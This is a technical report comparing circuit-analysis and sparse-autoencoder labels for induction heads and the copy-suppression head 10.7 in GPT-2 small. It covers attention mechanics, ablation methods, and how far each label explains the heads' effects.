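# Induction heads and copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small: circuit labels compared with sparse-feature labels

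## Attention heads, circuits and sparse features: what the comparison needs

An attention head is a component of a language model that carries information from earlier words in a text to the word where the model is making its next prediction. Researchers use two methods to label what a head does. In circuit analysis, they examine the head's weights and what changes when they switch the head off. In dictionary learning, they break the output of the head's whole layer into many small patterns and identify which ones the head produces. This report examines whether the two methods give the same head matching labels.

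GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, suits this comparison because researchers have studied two of its best-known kinds of head with both circuit analysis and sparse features, the patterns that dictionary learning produces. An induction head continues repeated text. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head attends to "Potter" and makes it more probable as the next word. A copy-suppression head lowers the probability of a word that the model is about to repeat from the text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced that behaviour in head 10.7, which is head 7 in layer 10, counting both from zero (the paper writes L10H7). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used sparse features to examine all 144 heads.

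Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers, and Nanda suggested the original idea for the dictionary project. Conmy also worked with Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) on *Interpretability in the Wild*, an earlier circuit study of the same model. The people who built the dictionary therefore knew the circuit labels in advance, so agreement between the two sets of labels is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that didn't know each other's results. It is still some evidence, because the two methods measure different things and could have disagreed.

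### The model and its residual stream

GPT-2 small has around 100 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it for interpretability research. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses sparse features to audit the model's mistakes. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers (Wolfram Research, *GPT-2 Transformer Trained on WebText Data*), and the model adds a second vector for the token's position.

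The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total with one vector for each position in the text. Each of the 12 layers that follow has 12 attention heads and then a feed-forward network (MLP). All of these components take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and what one component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it.

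After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's embedding vector is also the direction a component has to write in to raise that token's logit. Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the stream before each attention layer and MLP, and again before the unembedding. Most analyses of heads ignore or approximate it.

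### Inside one head

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts the next token. Each of its attention heads has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and works internally with vectors of 64 numbers (the model's width of 768 divided by its 12 heads per layer).

The head first computes a query from the residual stream at the final "to", using W_Q, and a key from the stream at every position up to and including that one, using W_K. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), gives a score for that position, and a softmax over the scores gives the attention weights. With i for the current position and j for the position that the head looks back to:

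a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i) · k(j) / 8 ]

Suppose the weight on "Mary" comes out at 0.7, with the remaining 0.3 spread over the other tokens. The head also computes a value vector at every position, using W_V, and averages the value vectors with the attention weights:

z(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) v(j)

In the example, z is 0.7 times the value vector at "Mary", plus small amounts of the other value vectors. W_O turns these 64 numbers into 768, which the head adds to the residual stream at the final "to". This makes information from "Mary" available at the position where the model predicts the next token.

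Standard code does the last step for the whole layer at once by joining the z vectors of the 12 heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the 12 results. Circuit analysis relies on that sum because it lets researchers study one head's term alone. The sparse features of Kissane and colleagues come from the joined vector, before the multiplication.

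### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

The four matrices act only in pairs. W_Q and W_K combine into the QK circuit, a single matrix that determines where the head attends. W_O and W_V combine into the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. Because the two circuits are separable, a head can behave in ways that look like bugs. Elhage and colleagues give an example from a one-layer model. If a single head makes "mind" more probable after "keep … in" and "bay" more probable after "keep … at", it must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current word affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but what the head writes from there depends only on "keep".

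Multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token changes the logit of another. The diagonal entries give the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit, so large positive values there indicate copying and large negative values indicate suppression.

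In a one-layer model, such tables cover everything a head can do. In GPT-2 small, earlier heads write to the residual stream that later heads read, so an earlier head can alter a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. To simplify the analysis, they record the attention weights on a given text and hold them fixed. In their attention-only models, with layer normalisation left out, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens and are easy to divide into contributions. This method does not explain the attention weights themselves.

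### From a head's output to the prediction

The final residual stream is a sum, so the logits are too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding, all multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Direct logit attribution reads off one of these terms. If a head's output has a dot product of 5 with the unembedding vector of "Mary" and 3 with that of "John", the head favours "Mary" by 2. These figures are not exact logits, because layer normalisation is applied before the unembedding. Wang and colleagues tried approximations that account for it, but these were complicated and gave similar results. More seriously, the method covers only what a head writes straight to the output. A head that works by changing a later head's attention may score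 close to zero.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. McDougall and colleagues use it on the text "All's fair in love and" to show that the stream entering head 10.7 already gives "love" a high probability as the next token. Unlike direct logit attribution, which covers only what one component adds to the stream, the logit lens covers the whole stream. Its output in early layers often makes little sense, so not finding a prediction there is weak evidence that none exists.

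### The name-completion task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues introduced as a test case for circuit analysis. The first part of the sentence contains two names, and the second part repeats one of them. The correct continuation is the other name. The repeated name is the subject (S), and its two occurrences are marked S1 and S2. The other name is the indirect object (IO).

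The order of the first two names can vary, and this gives two families of templates:

| Template | Example | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA (indirect object first) | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| BABA (subject first) | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |

The letters follow the order of the names in the completed sentence, with A for the indirect object and B for the subject. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence patterns, each usable in both orders, and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of places and objects. Every filler was a single token so that positions would line up across prompts.

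Wang and colleagues mainly measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change this difference, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and at that value the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a much lower accuracy of 79.7%, probably because of a difference in scoring. Wang and colleagues compare only the two names, whereas an ordinary accuracy score requires the correct name to beat every other token. They found that the correct name had an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens.

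### Switching a component off

Attribution shows what a component writes, and ablation tests whether the rest of the model depends on that output. The researcher replaces the output, lets the rest of the model run, and measures the change in the prediction, though it is not obvious what the replacement should be.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. If a head's output always indicates that a name comes next and varies only with which name, mean ablation keeps that information but removes the identity of the name.

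The choice of prompts for the average matters because every IOI prompt uses one name twice, and an average over IOI prompts would still carry information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role. A circuit is a part of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. To test a proposed circuit of 26 heads as a whole, they mean-ablated every head outside it, and the logit difference stayed at 87% of its original value.

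A third option, resample ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt. For example, we can run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replace one head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement is an activation the model actually produces, while an average may not be. The result depends on how the two prompts differ, which can be useful. If only the names differ, the swap tests the effect of the name information in the head's output. Wang and colleagues refined this method into path patching, which makes the swap only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from a head to the logits. This separates the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

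All three can understate a component's importance. McDougall and colleagues warn that other heads sometimes compensate for a missing head, so a small change in the output does not show that that head contributed nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders

The labels so far each describe a whole head, which works well if the head does only one thing. Kissane and colleagues start from the observation that heads, like neurons, are often polysemantic, meaning that they do unrelated things on different texts. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as few of the concepts are in use at once.

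A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector from the model, here the joined z of one layer, and rebuilds it from a large stock of directions:

z = Σᵢ fᵢ(z) dᵢ + b + ε(z)

Each dᵢ is a unit vector, and together they form the dictionary. The number fᵢ(z) is the activation of feature i on this input. The autoencoder computes it by taking a weighted sum of the entries of z and setting negative results to zero. On most tokens, the activation is zero. The bias b is a constant vector, and the error term ε(z) is the difference between z and its reconstruction.

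Training typically penalises the size of the error and the total activation of the features. The activation penalty is the reason to expect that features will separate concepts. Suppose a layer writes in direction *a* when the text is inside a question and in direction *b*, at right angles to it, when a name has just recurred, and that the two seldom coincide. A dictionary that contains *a* can rebuild the question case with one feature at activation 1. A dictionary that instead contains the directions halfway between *a* and *b* and halfway between *a* and minus *b* needs two features at about 0.71 each. Both rebuild the case without error, but the second has a higher total activation, about 1.4, so training favours the unmixed directions. In practice few features are active at once, about 16 on average in the layer-10 dictionary of Kissane and colleagues.

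A sparse feature does not necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise. Researchers check by looking at the texts where it is active and the tokens it makes more probable. Kissane and colleagues illustrate one feature that is active inside questions and raises the logit of the question mark, and another that is active after "aged 16 to" and raises the logit of "17".

Features can also be ablated. Kissane and colleagues replace a layer's activation with the full right-hand side of the equation, including the error term, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. They then set one fᵢ to zero and measure the change in the logit difference. This is again zero ablation, but of a feature that may capture only part of what a head does or may be spread over several heads. Because they keep the error term, the change comes from the chosen feature and not from the imperfect reconstruction.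 For the same reason, any part of a head's work that falls into the error term still reaches the output, but without a feature or label of its own.

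## The circuit account of induction heads

The label "induction head" describes a procedure for continuing repeated text. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again (A B … A → B). Elhage and colleagues found such heads in a two-layer attention-only model and worked out from the weights how they operate. The name refers to inductive reasoning, in this case the inference that B is likely to follow A again because it did so before.

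The argument for the label is that the rule applies to any A and B, so an induction head can repeat even a pair that never occurred in training. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a cruder form of copying, in which a head attends to earlier tokens that often followed the current token in the training data. Such a head can repeat "Potter" after "Harry" only if the pair was already plausible.

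### How two heads produce the pattern

A single attention layer can't do this. Before any head has run, the residual stream at B contains only B and its position, so a key computed there contains no information about the preceding token. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

Take the text "one fish two cats one", treating each word as one token. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it and writes down which token it found there. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "one" and compares it with the keys:

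| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query for "one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | fish | "one" came before | yes |
| 3 | two | "fish" came before | no |
| 4 | cats | "two" came before | no |
| 5 | one | "cats" came before | no |

The head therefore attends to "fish". Its OV circuit copies the token the head attends to, which raises the logit of "fish" as the next token. The head doesn't attend to either occurrence of "one", because the query matches the record of the previous token stored at each position, not the token at that position.

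In symbols, let tᵢ be the token at position i and e(tᵢ) its embedding. The induction head's attention score from position i to position j then contains the term

e(tᵢ)ᵀ M e(tⱼ₋₁)

where M is the product of the induction head's QK matrix and the previous-token head's OV matrix. If M gives high values when its two inputs are the same token, the head attends to positions whose predecessor equals the current token. When the text contains no such position, the head attends to the first token and has little effect.

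Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They ran the model on a string of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the expected positions. They also examined the eigenvalues of the two matrices the explanation depends on, one that matches tokens and one that copies them. A positive eigenvalue in the copying matrix means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but both matrices in the induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. The researchers had first noticed these heads because they interacted strongly with the previous-token head, but a strong interaction could have had either sign, so the check wasn't circular. They caution that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, since some matrices with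 only positive eigenvalues still lower the logits of some of their input tokens.

Later work suggests that training reaches this arrangement in a regular way. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified transformer on a minimal task and proved that its training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head, and the time this took grew with the square of the context length. The model is simplified, but the result makes the mechanism seem less likely to be an accident of one set of weights.

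### A definition by behaviour

The weight analysis becomes much harder in models with MLPs and many layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must have two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that would come next if the earlier sequence repeated.
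- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The definition allows the match to involve "the current and/or recent tokens", so it does not specify how much of the earlier text must match.

Wang and colleagues turned prefix matching into a number for GPT-2 small. They sampled 100 tokens at random and repeated them to make a sequence of 200. For a token at position i in the second half, the first occurrence is at i − 100 and the token after it is at i − 99. With a(i, j) for the attention weight as before, the induction score of a head is

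induction score = average of a(i, i − 99) over i = 101, …, 200

which they averaged over many such sequences. A head that always attended to the right place would score 1, while a head that spread its attention evenly over all the available positions would score about 0.007. The score does not cover copying. Wang and colleagues measured that separately, by direct logit attribution to the correct next token.

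Olsson and colleagues used the behavioural definition to argue for the hypothesis that induction heads cause most in-context learning, by which they mean that language models predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. Induction heads form during a short stretch of training in which in-context learning also improves sharply, and changes to the architecture that shift when the heads form also shift when this improvement happens. In small models, ablating the heads removes much of the in-context learning. The researchers regarded their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but they had only correlations to support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

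More recent ablations extend the causal evidence to larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of zero-ablating every induction head while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zero ablation can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons, but ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little harm. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for repeated patterns, but it does not show how much they contribute to in-context learning in general.

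Olsson and colleagues also proposed that the same mechanism can work on approximate matches, where the earlier token only resembles the current one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In a rhyming text, the head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", matching on the vowel sound, and then promotes a line break. Its OV circuit copies as a literal induction head's does, but the matching is looser. Induction scores miss this behaviour because they count only exact token matches. This is also true of the score in *HeadVis*, which is computed on ordinary text instead of random strings. A low score therefore doesn't rule out induction in the broader sense.

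### The induction heads of the name-completion circuit

In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues name four induction heads: 5.5 and 6.9, which fit the description well, and 5.8 and 5.9, which they call "fuzzy" because head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the expected token and head 5.9 also attends to tokens before the repeated name. Later papers also count head 5.1, which isn't on this list, as an induction head. Wang and colleagues found their heads by tracing effects backwards from the answer in the IOI task, so the list covers induction heads that matter for completing names and was not meant to include every induction head in the model.

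Two of the four, heads 5.5 and 6.9, also pass the general test. They are among the five heads with the highest induction scores in the model, and among the 20 that contribute most to the correct next token on repeated random sequences. Path patching also identified the previous-token heads they depend on, 2.2 and 4.11, which act through the induction heads' keys as the two-head mechanism requires. The researchers found no significant effect through the queries. They didn't do the eigenvalue analysis of Elhage and colleagues, so the evidence for the mechanism in GPT-2 small comes from interventions and attention patterns.

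In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the induction heads are active at the second "John" and attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Later heads use this output as a sign that "John" is a repeat, rather than to predict "went" as the next token, which would not help choose a name at the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues call these later heads S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). At the final "to", they attend to the second "John" and pass the information from there to the name mover heads, which copy names into the prediction. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

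The S-inhibition heads transmit two kinds of information: which name to avoid (the token signal) and where that name first appeared (the position signal). To trace these signals, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the induction heads together with those of the duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. Patching in outputs from sentences with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The two groups together therefore transmit the position of the repeated name and almost nothing about its identity. Because the researchers patched both groups at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the induction heads contribute on their own.

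Another test does show that the induction heads matter. With all four removed from the proposed circuit, the logit difference was 0.97. Restoring head 5.5 alone raised it to 2.12, and restoring head 6.9 alone raised it to 1.46.

Wang and colleagues did not work out how a head that attends to "went" encodes a position, though they suspected that the signal is mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. The label "induction head" correctly predicts where these heads attend in the IOI task, but it doesn't explain why their output contains a position signal.

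### Longer matches and other behaviour

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an induction head's effect on ordinary text the two-head mechanism explains. They studied an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, rather than GPT-2 small, and identified one previous-token head (0.0) and two induction heads (1.5 and 1.6) in it.

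They extended path patching so that it could test a whole explanation. An explanation lists the routes by which information reaches the induction heads. The researchers run the model on one text but feed every unlisted route with activations from another, then measure the absolute change in loss at each token. A score of 100% means that the loss never changes, and 0% means that the explanation does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. They began with the minimal mechanism and added routes:

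| Explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Minimal two-head mechanism | 28.2% |
| Same mechanism, with tokens also read through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Matches of up to three tokens | 55.2% |
| Head 1.5 can also choose a token to copy by what that token is | 73.5% |

Much of the shortfall in the first figure has little to do with the algorithm that the label describes. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of the token at that position. Letting the induction heads read these copies raises the score by 20 points, and the algorithm stays the same: match the current token to an earlier occurrence and copy the token that followed it.

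Longer matches do change the procedure. Suppose a text contains "the red fox" and "a red car", and then "the red" again. A match on "red" alone points equally to "fox" and "car", while a match on both tokens favours "fox". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that one first-layer head attended to several recent tokens, which would supply the information for such a match. Three tokens was the shortest window that performed well, though the gain was modest, at under seven points. They tested heads 1.5 and 1.6 together, so the result shows that the pair uses longer matches, but not that each head does. When Elhage and colleagues corrected an error in their own analysis, they similarly found that two of their induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

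The final addition covers a behavior other than induction, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". Head 1.5 also raises the probability of certain earlier tokens, especially names, whether or not the preceding text matches. This explains why the three-token version accounts for about three-quarters of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but less than half on uncommon tokens that merely recur. The induction label fits head 1.5 well where induction is useful, but it doesn't cover parroting elsewhere.

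### Several heads that pass one test

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five heads with the highest induction scores in GPT-2 small. Kissane and colleagues call it an open question why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. These heads may really be spare copies. Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, might explain why other heads take over when the name movers are missing. They also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and noted that heads can look redundant when researchers examine only a narrow range of text.

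Testing heads on repeated random sequences can establish that several of them perform induction, but not whether they need different amounts of matching text to do so, because these sequences cover a narrow range of inputs. By the tenth token of the second half, the last ten tokens all match the first half. A head that needs one matching token and a head that needs three will therefore both attend to the right place, and their scores will be nearly the same.

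## The circuit account of negative heads: from negative name mover to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues traced the name-completion task back from the answer and found two heads that work against the correct name. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers that supply the answer, lowered the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names. Replacing those of heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. In the sentence about Mary and John, these two heads lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", relative to that of "John".

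Wang and colleagues called the two heads negative name movers because they resemble the name movers in everything but sign. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. For each name mover, it was there more than 95% of the time. For the negative name movers, they first reversed the sign of the OV matrix and got a score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The two heads therefore suppress names about as reliably as the name movers copy them.

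This label describes what the heads do in one task, but it doesn't explain why a trained model would contain them. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model "hedge". The training loss at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. In their main test of the circuit, a smaller circuit that left out the negative heads, among others, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46. A researcher who judged circuits by this gap alone could have ignored heads 10.7 and 11.10.

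Olsson and colleagues had meanwhile found heads that behave similarly on repeated sequences. Like induction heads, they attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, but they lower that token's logit. McDougall and colleagues call this anti-induction. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, an anti-induction head attends to "Obama" and makes it less probable as the next word. Negative name movers and anti-induction heads thus had separate labels, each tied to one kind of artificial text.

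### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues proposed that both labels describe the same behaviour. They define a negative head as one that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular next tokens, and they argue that the negative heads of GPT-2 small do this mostly by copy suppression. The text "All's fair in love and" shows the steps:

1. **Prior copying.** Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. At "and", they predict "love".
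2. **Attention.** Head 10.7 computes its query from a residual stream that contains this prediction, and it attends back to the earlier "love".
3. **Suppression.** The head writes in the direction opposite to the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers the logit of "love" as the next token.

The softmax then gives the lost probability to other tokens, including "war". In a blog post that accompanied the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without head 10.7, the model continues the text with "love" again. The head only lowers "love", whether or not "war" is correct, so some other component has to make "war" the next most likely candidate.

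To see whether this happens in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They mean-ablated head 10.7 and looked for the tokens where the ablation raised the loss most. The top 5% of these accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. From this group they drew a sample and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

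- One of the ten most probable next tokens, according to the logit lens at the input to head 10.7, had already appeared in the text.
- That token was among the two that the head attended to most.
- That token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases. One example is a text about millions of Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess" passwords. After "easy-to-guess", the head suppresses a repeat of "Adobe", and the correct next word is "passwords". Another text mentions a tourist area in Beijing and begins its next sentence with "A university in". The head then suppresses a repeat of "Beijing", and the correct next word is "Northeastern".

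The conditions are strict enough to make the 80% figure informative, since a random token would almost never be among the ten most suppressed out of 50,000. But the sample contains only cases where the head was influential and helpful. It leaves out the remaining 95% of tokens, which account for the other half of the benefit, and all the tokens where the head did harm.

A head can affect the output directly or through later components, and copy suppression describes only the direct route. McDougall and colleagues therefore ablated the direct and indirect routes separately. Cutting the direct route raised the average loss by about 0.010, while cutting the indirect routes raised it by 0.0016. An explanation of what the head writes to the logits can therefore cover most of its effect on the loss. Both increases are small relative to an average loss of about 3, as is normal for one head out of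 144.

### What the weights show

Examples from web text can't show whether a head would treat other tokens in the same way, so McDougall and colleagues examined the weights. They multiplied the head's circuits by the embedding and unembedding matrices, but replaced each token's raw embedding with its "effective embedding", the output of the first MLP when its input is that token's embedding. They did this because deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP doesn't raise the model's loss. In their sample, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers seem to read a token's identity mainly from the MLP's output.

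For the OV circuit, the table is

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

where W_E and W_U are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and MLP₀ is the first MLP. Each column covers one attended token. If the head suppresses what it attends to, the diagonal entry, which is the effect on that token's own logit, should be among the most negative in its column. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, it was among the ten most negative. For 98.86%, it was in the most negative 5%, though this is a much looser criterion, since 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens.

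The tokens the head suppresses least are mostly function words, such as "of", "that", "their" and "the". A text that has used "Beijing" once is more likely to use it again, so it is useful for earlier layers to predict a repeat. An earlier "the" makes another "the" hardly any more likely, so there is little copying for a later head to correct.

The figures in the table rest on the assumption that the attended position contains information about only one token. In real text, earlier layers have mixed in information from other positions. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected pairs of positions in OpenWebText where head 10.7 placed more than 10% of its attention at one position on the other, and measured what the head wrote as a result. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of pairs, fairly close to the figure from the weights alone.

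The QK circuit needs a different kind of table, because on this account the query and the key contain different things. The query should contain a prediction about the next token and the key should contain the identity of an earlier token. The table is therefore

W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E)

with unembedding vectors on the query side and effective embeddings on the key side. Each row answers a hypothetical question. If the model were predicting "love" and every token in the vocabulary were available to attend to, which one would get the highest score? Copy suppression requires the answer to be "love" itself. For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row.

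A head that merely attends to earlier copies of the current token might also pass this test. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a prediction of "love" and the word "love" itself may be similar inputs to a head. To check this, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings on both sides, so that the query represented the current token rather than the predicted one. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower, with the median rank going from 1 to nearly 80 in a version of the test that includes the bias terms.

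Head 3.0, one of the duplicate-token heads, shows the opposite pattern. Its median rank was 2 when the query represented the current token and about 1,900 when it represented a prediction. Head 3.0 therefore responds to the token that is present, while head 10.7 responds mainly to the token that the model is about to predict. These two kinds of matching could be hard to distinguish from attention patterns alone. Head 10.7's rank of 80 out of 50,000 for the current token is still far from random, so it may retain some sensitivity to that token.

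These idealised inputs account for only part of the attention on real text. When McDougall and colleagues reduced the keys of heavily attended tokens to their effective embeddings, the attention on those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median fall was smaller, at 0.06, when the key also allowed for processing of the token by later layers. The query also contains a component outside the predicted token's unembedding direction. This component affects attention, and copy suppression doesn't explain it.

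### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

The tables show that head 10.7 can suppress copied tokens, but not how much of what it does on real text is copy suppression. To estimate this, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. If the model's predictions hardly change, the deleted parts mattered little.

The head's output at position i is a sum over positions j of the attention weight a(i, j) times a result vector r(j), which is the value vector v(j) after multiplication by W_O. The ablation restricts the contributions to this sum in two ways:

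- **The QK part** keeps contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, according to the logit lens, considers most probable as the next token. It replaces the others with their averages. In a text of 200 tokens, it keeps ten.
- **The OV part** reduces each contribution to its component along the unembedding vector of the token it comes from, and only if that component is negative. It discards anything the head writes in other directions, as well as anything that would raise the token's own logit.

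With u(j) for the unit vector along the unembedding of the token at j, and T(i) for the set of tokens that the QK part keeps, the head's remaining token-specific output is

Σ a(i, j) · min(0, r(j) · u(j)) · u(j), summed over j in T(i)

In the text about love and war, the ablation keeps only the part of the contribution from "love" to the position of "and" that lowers the logit for "love". It would remove any information about grammar or topic that the head also wrote there.

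The researchers then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. For the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q, it is

D = Σ p · log(p / q), summed over the vocabulary

They averaged D over OpenWebText, once for the preserving ablation and once for a mean ablation that removes the head's direct effect completely. The share of the effect explained is

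effect explained = 1 − (average D for the preserving ablation) / (average D for the mean ablation)

A score of 100% means the preserving ablation leaves the predictions unchanged, and 0% means it changes them as much as deleting the head's direct effect would.

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only where contributions come from (QK part) | 95.2% |
| Only what the head writes (OV part) | 81.1% |
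| Both | 76.9% |

The QK part of the ablation alone loses 4.8 points and the OV part alone loses 18.9, which add up to close to the 23.1 points that the full ablation loses. So most of the shortfall comes from what the head writes. It writes mainly from positions that contain likely next tokens, but some of what it writes there does more than lower those tokens' logits. This is less surprising given that the OV part reduces each vector of 768 numbers to a single number along a fixed direction.

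The explanation also accounts for a larger share of the head's effect where that effect is larger. McDougall and colleagues sorted the tokens into 100 equal groups by how much the mean ablation changed the prediction. In the group with the largest changes, the preserving ablation kept 88.1% of the effect.

### What 76.9% measures

McDougall and colleagues summarise this result by claiming that at least 76.9% of the role of head 10.7 is copy suppression. That wording is stronger than the measurement, because the figure depends on how one measures a change in the predictions. In an appendix, they repeat the calculation with the loss in place of the KL divergence. The preserving ablation explains 82% of the head's effect when they average the change in loss over all tokens, but only 45% when they average the absolute value of the change.

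Both can be true because loss changes in opposite directions cancel in a net total but not in a total of their sizes. Suppose that deleting the head raises the loss by 0.5 at one token and lowers it by 0.3 at another, while the preserving ablation raises it by 0.2 at the first token and lowers it by 0.16 at the second. The net changes are 0.2 for deletion and 0.04 for the ablation, so the ablation seems to explain 80% of the effect. The sizes of the changes add up to 0.8 and 0.36, which gives only 55%.

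Cancellation matters for head 10.7 because its direct effect does harm almost as often as it helps. Deleting that effect lowered the loss on nearly half of the tokens in OpenWebText. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, so this isn't peculiar to negative heads. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 do harm on most tokens, although their average effect is beneficial.

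The KL divergence has a weakness too, because it gives most weight to tokens that already have a high probability. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.1%, and an ablation doubles this to 0.2%. The loss at that token falls by 0.69, a large change, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The preserving ablation is likely to miss such cases, because it keeps contributions only from the tokens to which the model already gives the highest probabilities. McDougall and colleagues found that cases with a substantial change in loss and almost no KL divergence were more common than the reverse. In the blog post, they list their initial failure to notice this problem among the lessons of the project.

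The lower figure is fairer for a label meant to predict what the head does to each token. It is also closer to the measure Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for induction heads, where the best explanation accounted for 73.5% of the absolute change in loss. The two numbers come from different models and different interventions, so they don't show that induction is the better-understood behaviour. On the stricter measure, the copy-suppression account does better among the tokens where the loss changed most, with 73.3% explained. The cases it misses seem to be mostly ones where the head has little effect, many of them involving unlikely tokens.

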